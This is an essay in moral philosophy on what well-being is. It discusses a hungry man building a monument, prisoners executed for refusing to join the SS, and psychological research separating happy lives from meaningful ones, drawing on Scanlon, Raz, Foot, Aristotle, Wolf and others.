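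He also doubted that strangers have a general duty to raise each other's well-being. We must relieve other people's pain and distress when we can do so without great sacrifice, but that doesn't require estimating how well their lives are going overall. The villagers can therefore feed the man without having an opinion about whether he would be better off with the monument.

### Is well-being there in the background?

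In *On the Importance of Well-being*, Rodogno (2007) agrees that well-being is an inclusive good, but he thinks Scanlon draws the wrong conclusion from this. Friendship can be worth wanting both for its own sake and because it is part of a good life. Rodogno thinks people seldom mention their well-being because they take it for granted, and they start to think about it when something goes wrong.

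Suppose I plan to go to the cinema because I enjoy it, but a friend tells me that it has received several credible bomb threats. I stay at home, and if anyone asks why, I can say that going wouldn't have been good for me. Scanlon could reply that I simply don't want to die. Rodogno answers that being alive isn't valuable in itself, as we can see from incurable patients in agony, and that most people value it for the good things it makes possible. Rodogno's other example is a friend who always finds time to unload his problems on you but never asks about yours. You value friendship for its own sake, but eventually you will wonder whether this one is good for you.

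These examples make it plausible that people have some idea of their own good and fall back on it when in doubt. But Rodogno makes the stronger claim that when a choice affects only the chooser, nobody can have most reason to do what is worse for them. He imagines Michelangelo choosing between a life of great art with little pleasure and a life of ease with no great art. Nobody else's interests are at stake, and the easy life would be better for him. Rodogno thinks that, without a moral reason, artistic greatness can't justify the sacrifice. Scanlon disagrees, because he thinks one life can be more worth choosing than another even if it is worse for the person who lives it.

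Our reactions to this example are hard to trust, because anyone who thinks of Michelangelo's paintings also thinks of the millions of people who have enjoyed them, and Rodogno asks us to leave those people out. Without them, the sacrifice looks less sensible but not obviously foolish. Some people would rather do one thing superbly than be comfortable, and they don't seem to be mistaken about their reasons.

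On Rodogno's view, whether the man is acting reasonably depends largely on why he is building the monument. Rodogno accepts that someone may do their duty at the expense of their own good. If the man believes he owes the monument to his god, he may be acting reasonably even though it makes him worse off. If he just wants to build something magnificent, he should stop once the hunger harms his life more than the monument improves it. A friend who took this view would have to find out what the monument means to him before encouraging him.

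### Raz: hungry, but not worse off

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, shared many of Scanlon's doubts about the first job, but his own account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) makes success in valuable goals central to well-being. *Putting the Central Conflict to Rest* (Van Ackeren 2014) describes how Raz separated well-being from self-interest. For Raz, self-interest is "largely a biological notion", covering things like food and a moderate temperature, whereas well-being depends mainly on goals that a person has but could have avoided. Ronald Dworkin later drew a related distinction between people's comforts and what he called their critical interests, the hopes and convictions that they think make their lives a success.

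Raz concluded that frustrating a person's biological needs, or even shortening their life, does not reduce their well-being if this is a means to a valuable goal or a by-product they accept in pursuing it. So if the monument is worth building, the hungry man acts against his self-interest but does not reduce his well-being. A friend who wants to promote his well-being should help him build it.

This is hard to accept. If hunger doesn't reduce the man's well-being, then he gives up none of it for his god, and Raz has the same trouble explaining sacrifice as the desire theorists do. More plausibly, the monument makes his life better and the hunger makes it worse, even if he is right to keep building.

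Raz also gave a second definition, on which self-interest is a person's well-being minus their success in projects they value for contributing to other people's well-being. The monument is part of the man's self-interest by this definition, since he presumably isn't building it to make other people better off, but not by the first, since it isn't a biological need. Raz warned that the distinction between self-interest and well-being is rough and fails if we rely on it too heavily. In later work he dropped it and used the two terms interchangeably.

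One part of Raz's early account does give the friend a reason to bring food. Raz pointed out that meeting biological needs helps people to take up new goals and abandon old ones, and he thought this ability valuable whether or not a person wants it. If the man loses his faith next year, he will need to be well enough to do something else. The diet serves his interests in the sense that it is useful for most aims, whether or not it helps with his current one.

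In *The role of well-being*, Raz (2004) still held that well-being consists in wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. But he argued that it is misleading to say that when we care about people, what we care about is their well-being. A friend who took this seriously would begin by paying attention to the man and the things he cares about, not by asking which gift would raise his well-being more.

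### Darwall: what someone who cares would want

Stephen Darwall thinks the idea of a person's good comes from caring about people, and that a person's welfare is what someone who cares about them should want for them, for their sake. Scanlon notes that Darwall distinguishes this from what the person has reason to want. Even if the man has an excellent reason to build the monument, caring about him may give his friend an excellent reason to wish he would eat.

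This makes good sense of the second job. It explains why parents and friends naturally think of well-being when they consider someone else, although people seldom think of it in the middle of their own projects. Barrett looked at a person's own desires, whereas Darwall looks at what anyone who cared about that person should want for them.

Critics worry that the definition is circular, because caring about someone may just be wanting what is good for them. Darwall needs another way for us to recognise care, such as thinking of how people feel about a sick child. *Contractualism, Personal Values, and Well-Being* (2014) raises a different problem, using the example of a man so evil that he is unworthy of care. If something can be bad for a person only if they are worthy of care, then his punishment isn't bad for him, however much it hurts. That seems wrong. Darwall could answer that everyone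 is worthy of care, but then his account of well-being depends on a moral claim that some people reject.

The monument case shows another limit of Darwall's definition, which explains why welfare matters to those who care about someone but leaves open what welfare consists of. Two friends may both care about the man, yet one may want him to eat properly while the other wants him to finish the work he was born to do. The definition implies that what is good for him is what they *should* want for him, but to know what they should want, they need some idea of what is good for people.

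Darwall suggests that when someone has good reason to choose a life that is worse for him, a benefactor's concern for his sake may conflict with respect for him as an autonomous agent, entitled to run his own life. So a friend's care for the hungry man gives her a reason to bring him food, and her respect gives her a reason not to interfere with the monument. It is less clear that respect requires her to help build it, since she can respect his choice by keeping quiet about his diet.

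### Stone, food or both

Scanlon discussed a similar case, in which someone has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, although it will probably leave them worse off overall, and can't do it without help from friends or family. He thought that the friends or family may have reason to help, but that the answer could depend on whether they are friends, lovers or parents. A parent might reasonably worry more about the lost well-being, while a friend who met the man through their shared religion might feel that the monument is the kind of thing she should help with. Scanlon added that a clearer definition of well-being wouldn't settle this.

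If the friend helps with the monument, her reason will differ from the man's. Scanlon makes this point about a campaign to save Venice. The campaigner wants to save the city because it is worth saving, but a benefactor who doesn't care about Venice might donate because he wants the campaigner to succeed. In the same way, an atheist could carry stones for the sake of the man, who is building the monument for his god. She can help without believing in the monument, but she has to think his success is worth something, either because it would be good for him or because it matters so much to him.

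In practice, she may not have to choose between the two gifts. The man is going hungry because he spends what he has on stone, so if she cooks for him every evening, he can eat and keep building. The dilemma returns if he sells the food to buy more stone. She could insist on watching him eat, but overriding his choice for his own good would be paternalistic, and he might reasonably resent it.

Still, she has good reason to start with food. Hunger is bad for him on nearly every view except Raz's early one, and even Raz thought people need their health to change their minds. He is also unlikely to finish the monument if he is starving. If he is eating enough and asks her to help with the stone, she can say yes, even if she thinks he would be happier doing something else.

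## Prisoners who died for resisting Hitler: is acting well the same as living well?

A friend can feed the man with the monument and also help him build it. A farm boy from the Sudetenland, the border region that Hitler took from Czechoslovakia in 1938, had no such compromise. On 3 February 1944 he wrote to his parents that he and a friend had refused to join the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, and would both die for it. They would "rather die than stain our consciences with such deeds of horror".

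The letter in *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), by the British moral philosopher Philippa Foot, comes from *Dying We Live*, a book about people the Nazis condemned. Foot had already used the book in *Natural Goodness* (2001) for a partly invented group she called the Letter-Writers. In her version, they can go home to their families if they stop resisting the Nazis, and they refuse even though they long to go.

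The Letter-Writers are a hard case for eudaimonists, who hold that living well consists wholly or mainly in acting well. These prisoners acted as well as anyone could, yet by ordinary standards their lives ended terribly. In the *Philippa Foot* episode of the radio show Philosophy Talk, Ray Briggs suggested that refusing to become a Nazi was in a sense good for the farm boy, since becoming one would have been a blemish on his life forever. Josh Landy wasn't sure how something could be good for you if it led to your death.

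A eudaimonist might try to avoid the difficulty by arguing that guilt could have ruined the rest of the boy's life, in which case even a hedonist would have told him to refuse. Foot agreed that remorse is a real harm, but she thought this argument involved special pleading, because some wrongdoers don't suffer. She also thought it unrealistic to suppose that the boy no longer wanted to live or no longer feared being hanged.

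### Aristotle on Priam and the brave man

Aristotle's word *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", means living well over a whole life. He thought it consisted in activity that expresses virtues such as courage, justice and wisdom, but that it also required some luck. Priam, the king of Troy in Greek legend, prospered until old age and then lost his sons and his city. Aristotle thought nobody would call a man happy after such an end.

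But Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, also held that no happy man can become miserable, because he will never do anything hateful or mean. He makes the best of his circumstances, as a good general does with the army he has. So Priam is no longer happy, but he isn't wretched in the way a wicked man is. The same seems true of the farm boy. Aristotle wrote that people who say a good man is happy even on the rack are "talking nonsense".

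A later passage, in Book IX, suggests a much better outcome for the boy. Aristotle says a good person should love himself, because what he wants for himself is the noble, meaning what is fine and admirable in action. Such a man will give up money and honours for his friends or his country, and will die for them if he must. He prefers one great action to many trivial ones, and those who die for others choose "a great prize" for themselves. Taken alone, this passage implies that the farm boy gained more than he lost by refusing.

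In Book III of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that the happier and more virtuous a brave man is, the more the thought of death will pain him, because his life is most worth living and he knows that he is losing the greatest goods. Aristotle thinks this pain makes him no less brave, and perhaps braver.

These passages don't contradict each other, because a man can choose the best thing available and still lose a great deal. But it is hard to see how a single noble act could be worth more to someone than forty years of a good life, which would contain many noble acts. The claim is more plausible if the forty years would not have been good. If the farm boy had saved his life by joining the SS, he would have spent some of those years helping to commit the horrors he described, and he would have had the rest only because he agreed to help.

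### The Stoics and McDowell: nothing lost

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, held that happiness doesn't depend on luck at all. They taught that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness. They called health, freedom and the company of one's family "preferred indifferents", things a sensible person would choose when nothing more important was at stake but that make no difference to anyone's happiness. On this view, the farm boy gave up things it was reasonable to prefer but lost none of his happiness.

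On the Stoic view, nobody can take away a good person's happiness. But if the Nazis took nothing from their prisoners that mattered to happiness, it is hard to say why hanging a boy is so much worse than taking his coat. A Stoic can say that hanging him is a far greater injustice, but explaining why will surely involve how much a person loses by dying. The philosopher Neera Badhwar has made the related objection that the Stoics recommend kindness and courage partly because these help people get food, safety and friendship, yet hold that getting those things makes no difference to anyone's happiness.

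John McDowell defended a more modest claim in a 1980 essay on Aristotle. He argued that someone who has really taken a certain view of human excellence to heart also acquires a way of judging gains and losses. By that standard, nothing they could get by acting badly is an advantage, and nothing they must give up to act well is a loss, however desirable it may be by other standards.

Suppose someone offers you a large sum to poison your neighbour. If you are a decent person, the money gives you no reason at all to do it, and you don't feel poorer after refusing it. McDowell said that in such cases virtue "silences" the opposing reasons rather than merely outweighing them.

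This is convincing about the bribe, but harder to accept when the forgone gain is the rest of one's life. McDowell can allow that the farm boy could have been terrified and missed his parents badly, so long as neither feeling gave him a reason to sign. Still, it would have been strange for the boy to say he was losing nothing, and he begins his letter by telling his parents that he has bad news.

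A person also gets McDowell's standard only by already caring about virtue. A neighbour who thinks the boy threw his life away can't discover his mistake by adding up pleasures or fulfilled desires, because by those measures he may be right. McDowell accepted this, since he wasn't trying to give selfish people a reason to be good.

### Foot's middle answer

Foot changed her mind more than once about whether the virtues benefit the people who have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* entry, she first argued that they necessarily do. By 1978 she thought that justice and charity may benefit only other people, because they can require extreme sacrifice. Her last attempt to answer the question is in *Natural Goodness*.

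In that book she took the happiness that counts as the human good to be the enjoyment of good things, meaning enjoyment in pursuing and attaining right ends. The Letter-Writers can't have both the enjoyment and the right ends. If they collaborate, they may enjoy their families again, but only by betraying other people. If they refuse, they act well but have nothing left to enjoy. Regan (2016), in *The 'Ought' of Flourishing in Elizabeth Anscombe's 'Modern Moral Philosophy'*, quotes John Hacker-Wright on how this differs from the "no loss" view, which holds that a virtuous person under torture is flourishing because he is acting well. Foot would say that he is living well in one respect but is suffering and unhappy.

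So she thought the Letter-Writers sacrificed their happiness in one sense but not in another. What they longed for was wholly good in the abstract. But they couldn't get it by just and honourable means, and they wouldn't have regarded what they could get by giving in as their happiness. They might have said that happiness "was not something possible for them".

*Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, an essay on the book, also explains why acting well isn't enough. Instead of killing a resister, a regime might lock her up alone for years with nothing to read or write. She can still make virtuous choices. But living virtuously also includes listening to a friend or understanding what a child is trying to say, and she can't do these things by herself. If happiness consists in activity, as Aristotle thought, a government can take away much of someone's happiness without making her a worse person.

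Foot's definition of happiness has a drawback. She pointed out that Wittgenstein said at the end of his life that it had been wonderful, although he was not happy in any ordinary sense. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command* summarises Hare's reply that happiness of this kind is an ideal. Foot wanted to base judgments about goodness on facts about human life, much as we judge a wolf by how wolves live, but Hare doubts that such facts can show that this ideal is the human good. People who admire the Letter-Writers will find her description of them accurate, but someone who thinks they were foolish could accept every fact about them and prefer a different ideal.

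### If nothing was lost, why admire them?

Critics object that eudaimonism makes self-sacrifice impossible, much as Overvold objected to desire theories. If signing up would not have been better for the farm boy, then on Overvold's definition he made no sacrifice. Yet people admire him largely because of what he lost by refusing.

Julia Annas, who defends an ancient style of ethics in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), distinguishes the circumstances of a life from the living of it. Health, money and a family are circumstances, and she holds that happiness lies in what a person does with them, much as a potter's skill lies in what she does with the clay. This lets a eudaimonist say that the boy's circumstances were dreadful and that he had good reason to grieve over them. The Nazis, not his refusal, caused the loss of the life he wanted, since agreeing would not have brought it back.

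Annas also denies that virtuous people are secretly working for their own happiness. In her view, they aim at helping a friend or refusing an injustice, and they live well by acting for those reasons. The letter fits her description, since the boy explains his refusal by what he knows the SS do and doesn't mention any prize. This answers the suspicion that Aristotle's brave man is merely greedy for nobility, or at least shows that he doesn't have to be.

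But the reply about sacrifice works only if the alternative is wrong. In *Well-Being and Virtue* (2007), which criticises the Aristotelian view, Daniel Haybron describes a diplomat near the end of her career. She could retire to a pleasant life with her husband or take on one more exhausting assignment that would do a great deal of good. Taking the assignment would be admirable, but retiring seems obviously better for her. Since she is fully entitled to retire, no eudaimonist can say that her retirement would be tainted.

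A sensible eudaimonist will agree with Haybron about her. Living well doesn't require always doing the most heroic thing available. She may live very well in retirement, which has room for friendship, generosity and good judgment, and she gives up some of that happiness if she goes. The father in Overvold's example, who died so that his sons could go to college, could also have stayed alive without doing anything wrong. Foot's account allows that he sacrificed his happiness in the full sense.

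This implies, oddly, that the diplomat who gives up a few quiet years makes a true sacrifice, whereas the farm boy, who gives up everything, makes one only in a sense. The worse the alternative, the less a person seems to sacrifice by refusing it. A eudaimonist can answer that the boy lost far more than the diplomat, and that "sacrifice" is the wrong word for what other people have taken from you. That is reasonable to say of the father of a murdered child. It fits the boy less well, because he had a choice, and might have had a future with his parents if he had chosen differently.

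Shelly Kagan's *Me and My Life* (1994) offers the critic another way to put this, by separating how well a person's life goes from how well off the person is. A man may die content although his wife, children and colleagues have deceived him for years. Perhaps his life went badly, but Kagan doubts that the deception made *him* worse off, because it never affected his mind or body. The critic could likewise say that refusing gave the farm boy a finer or more meaningful life without making him any better off.

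The eudaimonist can reasonably reply that the deceived man's misfortune happens without his knowledge, but a person who joins the SS changes himself. He learns to give certain orders and to stop noticing certain things, which affects him as directly as an illness would. So the boy's choice affected him as well as the story of his life, though a critic can still ask whether becoming a worse person is bad for someone who doesn't mind.

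### Wicked people who seem to do well

Foot accepted that wicked people can enjoy their lives. She even thought that some Nazis had taken deep satisfaction in what they saw as service to a great cause. She argued that they still lacked the human good, starting from the idea of benefiting someone.

In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot brings up Frederick and Rosemary West, an English couple who abused and murdered children and young women. Would someone who had made it possible for them to go on getting their horrible pleasures have benefited them? "Surely not!" said Foot. Benefiting someone means doing something for their good, so the Wests' good can't have included those pleasures.

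But people may instead refuse to call this a benefit because the word sounds approving and the accomplice did something monstrous to the victims. To test Foot's claim, we need a case without victims. Suppose someone gives a sadist a staged film that he believes is real, and he has a delightful evening while nobody gets hurt. Some people will say that he had a good evening and others that it did him no good at all, and the meaning of "benefit" doesn't settle which of them is right.

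Foot's general account of living things doesn't settle the question either. She thought that benefiting a plant or an animal means helping it live the life characteristic of its kind. But bull elk characteristically fight each other for mates, so one bull does well by keeping another from doing well. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* concedes that her account of goodness doesn't rule out a similar arrangement among humans. An argument that humans can't flourish at each other's expense has to rest on something specific to human life.

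Foot also gave a more personal argument in her interview with Lewis, *Philippa Foot*. Someone might say that they couldn't count anything as happiness if they got it by betraying their friends. She said this would be true even if a "happy brick" were going to fall on their head afterwards and wipe out the memory, so the reason need not be that shame would spoil it. Many people would say the same about themselves. But this is how a loyal person thinks about happiness, and a traitor who is pleased with his villa may think about it quite differently.

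L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), concluded that a person's own point of view must determine whether their life is good for them, provided that view is informed and really theirs. Virtue is different from welfare, since we can easily imagine a paragon of virtue who gets little satisfaction from being one. Sumner also asks who is supposed to decide which lives are good for a person if that person's own view doesn't settle it.

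Badhwar replies in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being* that the unhappy paragon shows only that virtue isn't sufficient for well-being, and that it might still be necessary. In her own theory, well-being is happiness in a worthwhile life. Such a life requires autonomy, the disposition to think for oneself about important matters, and reality-orientation, the disposition to seek the truth about them and live accordingly. So good values benefit a person only if the person finds joy in them, and someone with bad values lacks well-being however much joy they have. Anyone who knows these standards can apply them to a person's life, though it would usually be presumptuous to tell the person the result.

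An obedient SS man who believes what his superiors tell him about Jews neither faces reality nor thinks for himself. A criminal who does both is a harder case. Badhwar argues in her book that someone who faced reality would see that other people matter just as he does, and so would hardly ever be cruel. This will persuade only those who already think it is a fact that other people matter in this way.

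Badhwar is also defining the *highest* good for a person, so a prosperous criminal may fall short of it and still be better off than he would be in prison. She accepts that luck and heroism can leave the most virtuous people less happy than others, and that in extraordinary circumstances an unjust act might be necessary to protect the main sources of someone's happiness. Her theory therefore implies that neither dying nor living in the SS would have given the farm boy the best kind of life, but not which would have been better for him.

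### What his mother should say

Suppose the boy's mother had visited him while he could still sign, and had begged him to do it for his own sake. If McDowell is right, she would have been wrong about what was good for him, not just asking him to put his own good before other people's lives. Foot would add that what she wanted for him, to be safe at home, was entirely good, but that signing couldn't give it to him. According to Sumner, she may have been right about what was good for him. But she would still have been asking him to take part in murder, which is reason enough not to ask.

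Foot's essay on the farm boy also allows us to separate acting well from living well. She argued that if a theory of rational choice implies that he chose irrationally, we should reject the theory. She didn't have to prove that refusing served his interests. The mother could therefore agree that he was right to refuse, and tell him so, while believing that his refusal was the worst thing that could have happened to him.

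The disagreement has more practical effect in ordinary cases, where wrongdoing is less obvious and people offer "think of yourself" as friendly advice. If a friend urges the prison officer to keep quiet about the torture because she will lose her job, a eudaimonist will say that he has misjudged what is good for her, since she would be keeping her salary by ignoring wrongdoing. The eudaimonist may be wrong, but the friend has also assumed an answer, and the officer may not think a career kept this way is any good to her.

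Eudaimonism could also mislead a helper in the opposite direction. Aristotle remarked that a good man may leave a noble action to his friend, since it can be nobler to cause the friend to act than to act himself. If dying for others is a great prize, someone might push a friend towards martyrdom for the friend's own good. Badhwar's version guards against this. She argues that values do a person no good unless they adopt them as their own, so a helper can set an example, try to persuade, or support the person's permissible aims, none of which amounts to choosing a heroic death for them. A helper who relies on virtue to judge another person's good can also be wrong about virtue, as many fathers were when they thought it honourable for their sons to join the SS.

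Foot observed that there are two ways to benefit a living thing. We can heal it, as St Jerome healed the lion's paw, or protect it from its surroundings, as Noah sheltered his animals from the flood. Nothing in the farm boy needed healing. Anyone who wanted to help him had to change his options, for instance by hiding him in a barn until the war ended so that he could go home without having joined.

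## A survey that separated happy lives from meaningful ones

Anyone who thinks the farm boy's refusal gave his life meaning but did him no good assumes that meaning and well-being are different. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (2013), the psychologists Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues looked for a similar division in the lives of ordinary people. They compared meaning with happiness, by which they meant feeling good and being satisfied with one's life. Happiness in this sense is the whole of well-being only if something like hedonism is true.

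Their main evidence came from 397 adults who answered up to three online surveys over a month. About two thirds were women, the average age was about 35, and nearly half had children. To measure happiness, the psychologists asked people to rate three statements from 1 to 7, such as "In general I consider myself happy". They measured meaning with three parallel statements, such as "In general I consider my life to be meaningful". Participants decided for themselves what the words meant. They also answered questions about their health, money, worries and friendships, and rated how much each of 37 activities, from praying to texting, "reflects me".

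People who rated themselves happy mostly found their lives meaningful too. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. To find the differences, Baumeister and colleagues held one rating constant while they examined the other. In effect, they asked what went with happiness among people who found their lives equally meaningful, and what went with meaning among people who were equally happy. In the results below, a figure between about −0.1 and 0.1 could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

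| | Happiness, with meaning held constant | Meaning, with happiness held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding life easy | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Being healthy | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Being able to buy what one needs | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Feeling connected to others | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Being "a giver" | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| Being "a taker" | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Thinking about the past and future | −0.31 | 0.11 |
| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |
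| Number of bad events in one's life | −0.38 | 0.18 |

Health, money and an easy life were associated with happiness but had almost nothing to do with meaning. Parents who spent more time looking after their children found their lives more meaningful but were no happier. Baumeister and colleagues suggested that happiness comes from getting what one needs and wants, as it does for other animals. They proposed that people judge whether their lives are meaningful by ideas they learn from their culture, which connect the present with the past and future. From the survey data, they described a meaningful but unhappy person, who worries, argues, thinks a great deal about old struggles and does a lot for other people. They thought this life was in some ways more admirable than a happy one without meaning.

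They also asked 124 students which words went with happiness and which with meaning. The students associated meaning with words such as "lasting" and happiness with words such as "fleeting". The students seem to have been wrong about happiness, because in the main survey people's happiness ratings were at least as stable over the month as their ratings of meaning.

The paper's summary associates happiness with being a taker and meaning with being a giver. The evidence linking givers to meaning is fairly strong, but the evidence linking takers to happiness is not. The correlation between being a taker and being happy was only 0.06. The only other support for that link is that people who called themselves givers were a little less happy than others who found their lives equally meaningful.

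### What the correction does to the numbers

People in real life usually differ in how meaningful they find their lives, and the results look different when meaning is not held constant. Without that adjustment, people who said they generally try to help others in need were slightly happier than other people (0.11) and found their lives more meaningful (0.24). When the psychologists held meaning constant, the figure for happiness fell to −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that helping makes a life more meaningful, which in turn makes the helper happier. Someone who relied on the adjusted figure and gave up helping others in order to be happier might well be disappointed.

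The correction matters even more for stress. Calculating back from the published figures gives an uncorrected correlation of roughly −0.2 between stress and meaning, so people under more stress tended to find their lives *less* meaningful. The same calculation gives weaker negative correlations for anxiety and for bad events.

The sign changes because the correction compares people who are equally happy. Suppose two people are equally happy, but one is under much more stress. Something must be keeping the stressed person's happiness up, and a sense that life is meaningful is a good candidate. Among equally happy people, then, those with more stress will tend to report more meaning, even if stress adds nothing to it. The survey therefore doesn't show that taking a more stressful job would make someone's life more meaningful.

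The causes could also run in several directions. Demanding projects may bring both meaning and worry, or people who have suffered may cope by finding meaning in what happened to them. Baumeister and colleagues suggested both explanations, but researchers can't distinguish between them with a survey like theirs.

The researchers acknowledged other weaknesses. They had calculated so many correlations that some were bound to look important by chance, and they left out a few that "made little or no sense". Omitting these is understandable, but it makes the remaining pattern look neater than the data. Some odd results stayed in. People who thought that watching television reflected them found their lives more meaningful but were less happy, and snoozing was also associated with meaning. A preregistered study, in which researchers commit to their predictions and analysis before seeing any data,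 would test the theory better. According to a British Psychological Society summary of the research, the findings were also specific to North American culture and depended on how each participant understood happiness and meaning.

### Later studies, and what they asked

Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, looked for the emotions that best identify each kind of life in studies of 158 and 435 people. In both studies, happiness, satisfaction and a lack of regret identified a happy life, while hope and passion identified a meaningful one. In the larger study, people with meaningful lives also reported more enjoyment and relatively little unhappiness or hate. Grief was instead associated with a "psychologically rich" life, one full of varied and interesting experiences. The results support the distinction between happiness and meaning, though people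 with meaningful lives sound more cheerful here than in the 2013 survey, which linked meaning to worry and giving. The new studies don't directly test the 2013 findings, because they examined emotions rather than stress or generosity.

Much larger surveys have asked such different questions that their results are hard to combine. A 2023 review, *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, lists surveys covering as many as 132 countries. One asked people whether their lives had "an important purpose or meaning". Another, in 85 countries, asked how often they thought about the meaning and purpose of life, which someone might do because they can't find any. A Danish survey asked whether people felt part of a larger whole. *Searching for meaning is associated with costly prosociality* (2021) instead measured how much people were looking for meaning, and linked it to willingness to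 help others at a cost to oneself.

All these questions are about whether people find their lives meaningful, and the philosopher Kauppinen (2015) points out in *Meaningfulness* that they could be mistaken. If you gave yourself a higher score than Nelson Mandela would have given himself, your life wouldn't necessarily be more meaningful than his. Kauppinen thinks a life is meaningful if it is fitting for the person to take pride in it or for others to admire it, but people can take pride in something worthless. Ordinary people seem to use a similar standard when they judge other people's lives. In the experiments in *What makes a life meaningful* (2022), participants thought a life was more meaningful if the person succeeded at valuable goals, and if the parts of the life formed a coherent whole.

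Kauppinen also doubts that happiness and the feeling of meaning are separate. His example is Levin in Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, who has a loving family, good health and a prosperous estate, but is so troubled by the thought that his life has no point that he hides a rope to keep from hanging himself. Few people would call him happy. Kauppinen argues in *Meaning and Happiness* (2014) that felt meaning is a key part of happiness. If so, Baumeister and colleagues removed part of happiness when they held meaning constant, leaving something closer to comfort and good cheer. It would be no surprise that this remainder correlated with health and money.

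### A meaningful and miserable doctor

Suppose a doctor has run the only clinic in a poor district for thirty years. Far fewer children there die young because of her, and she loves the work. But she is exhausted and lonely, lies awake worrying about supplies, and has more bad days than good ones. She could have had a pleasant practice in the capital, with time for friends. On the 2013 questions she would probably give herself a 7 for meaning and a 2 for happiness. We can't tell from these scores whether she would have been better off in the capital, because that depends on whether meaning is part of well-being.

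The philosopher Susan Wolf finds meaning hard to classify as either self-interest or morality. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." A person must love or be gripped by something worth caring about, and be actively engaged with it. If the doctor treated her patients but felt nothing for the work, Wolf would doubt that it gave her life much meaning. Wolf would also hold that copying out *War and Peace* by hand gave her life no meaning, even if she loved doing it.

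Wolf's argument for a separate category starts with what people do out of love. A mother stays up most of the night to make sure the wings on her daughter's butterfly costume stand out at a good angle. She does it because she loves her daughter, not because she thinks losing sleep is good for her or because she has a moral duty to perfect the wings. Wolf thinks much of what gives life meaning is like this, and that people who think only about being happy and being good will overlook it.

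The example describes motives well, but Kauppinen replies that a person's motive for doing something doesn't determine whether it benefits them. A cellist may think only about the music while she practises, but becoming an excellent musician may still be good for her. Likewise, the doctor thinks about her patients, but running the clinic could be one of the best things in her life. Wolf herself sometimes makes the weaker claim that the idea of self-interest is indeterminate, and that there may be no answer to whether a more meaningful life is better for a person than an easier and more pleasant one. If she is right, the doctor's friends could know every fact about both lives and still be unable to say which was better for her.

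Kauppinen is more willing to count meaning as good for the person. He thinks it may be better for us to devote ourselves to doing right by others, or to art or science, than to strive for our own contentment. He also disagrees with Wolf about love. If Gandhi had found the struggle for Indian independence boring but had pursued it with all his ability, Kauppinen thinks it would still have given his life meaning, because it would still have been fitting for him to feel fulfilled by it. So if the doctor stopped loving her work in her twentieth year and carried on just as well, Wolf would say that her life had lost meaning and Kauppinen would not. Kauppinen also thinks that the meaning of a life depends on how it develops. If the doctor used what she learnt in her first ten years to train nurses and open a second clinic, her life would be more meaningful than if she had done the same work every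 year for thirty years.

### Can a life gain meaning at the person's expense?

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues that meaning and well-being are different because one can increase without the other. On his theory, as Kauppinen describes it, people's lives gain meaning when they use their reason in a positive way on the fundamental conditions of human existence, such as our ability to think and relate to one another, or the laws of nature. Kauppinen objects that a great painting can give its painter's life meaning even if its subject isn't fundamental to anything. But the doctor's work easily meets Metz's condition, since health underlies almost everything else her patients do.

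*Well-Being and Meaning in Life* (Hammerton, 2022) examines arguments, including Metz's, for distinguishing well-being from meaning. In one of Metz's arguments, two people spend their lives on the sofa eating junk food and watching old sitcoms, but the second enjoys the snacks slightly more. The second person's life is slightly better for the person living it, but no more meaningful. This is convincing, but it shows only that well-being includes something that meaning leaves out. Meaning could still be one part of well-being, alongside pleasure.

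To rule this out, Metz needs something that makes a life more meaningful without making it any better for the person. He suggests a patriot who dies for her country's independence. But Hammerton replies that several theories of well-being count such a death as a possible gain for her. On a desire theory, dying could be best for her if she wanted independence strongly enough, as the arithmetic about Overvold's father showed. An objective-list theorist who includes moral excellence can also say that she gained something. She might have gained more by living longer, but then she might also have done more meaningful things.

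Metz's other example is Vincent van Gogh, whose paintings became famous after his death. Metz thinks this made van Gogh's life more meaningful but no better for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), revised in June 2026, also suggests that well-being applies only to living things. If other districts copy the doctor's clinic after she dies, many people will think her life achieved more than anyone realised, but few will think she is now better off. Such cases are probably the best evidence that meaning and well-being are distinct, but some desire theorists would reject it because they think a person can benefit when their wishes come true after their death.

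Another way to separate well-being from meaning is to say that well-being depends only on a person's experiences and attitudes, while meaning depends on everything else worth having. Hammerton attributes this view to Aaron Smuts, who thinks that life in Nozick's experience machine is unappealing because it lacks meaning. Many people would refuse such a life. *An everlasting love* (2023) describes a study in which most participants preferred a pill that helped them function in the real world to a machine that simulated pleasant experiences. On Smuts's view, the doctor's life is meaningful but goes badly for her, and she would have been better off in the capital.

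Hammerton objects by imagining that evil scientists kidnap you and connect you to the machine while you sleep. You go on having exactly the experiences you would have had anyway, while your family grieves for you. Smuts has to say that the scientists have made no difference to how well your life goes for you, which is hard to believe.

Hammerton's solution is that the same goods contribute to both meaning and well-being but combine in different ways. He draws on Thomas Hurka's idea that the balance between different goods affects their total value. Suppose a life must contain a reasonable mixture of goods to go well, but can be very meaningful because of one enormous achievement. Then the doctor could have a highly meaningful life that went rather badly for her, even though her achievement adds to both its meaning and her well-being.

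### Does meaning belong on the list?

An objective-list theorist has to decide whether to count meaning among the things that make a life go better. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being* (2015), defends a list of five: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. To test whether something belongs on the list, he imagines two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of it. If the life with more of it is better for the person, and no other item on the list explains why, it belongs on the list.

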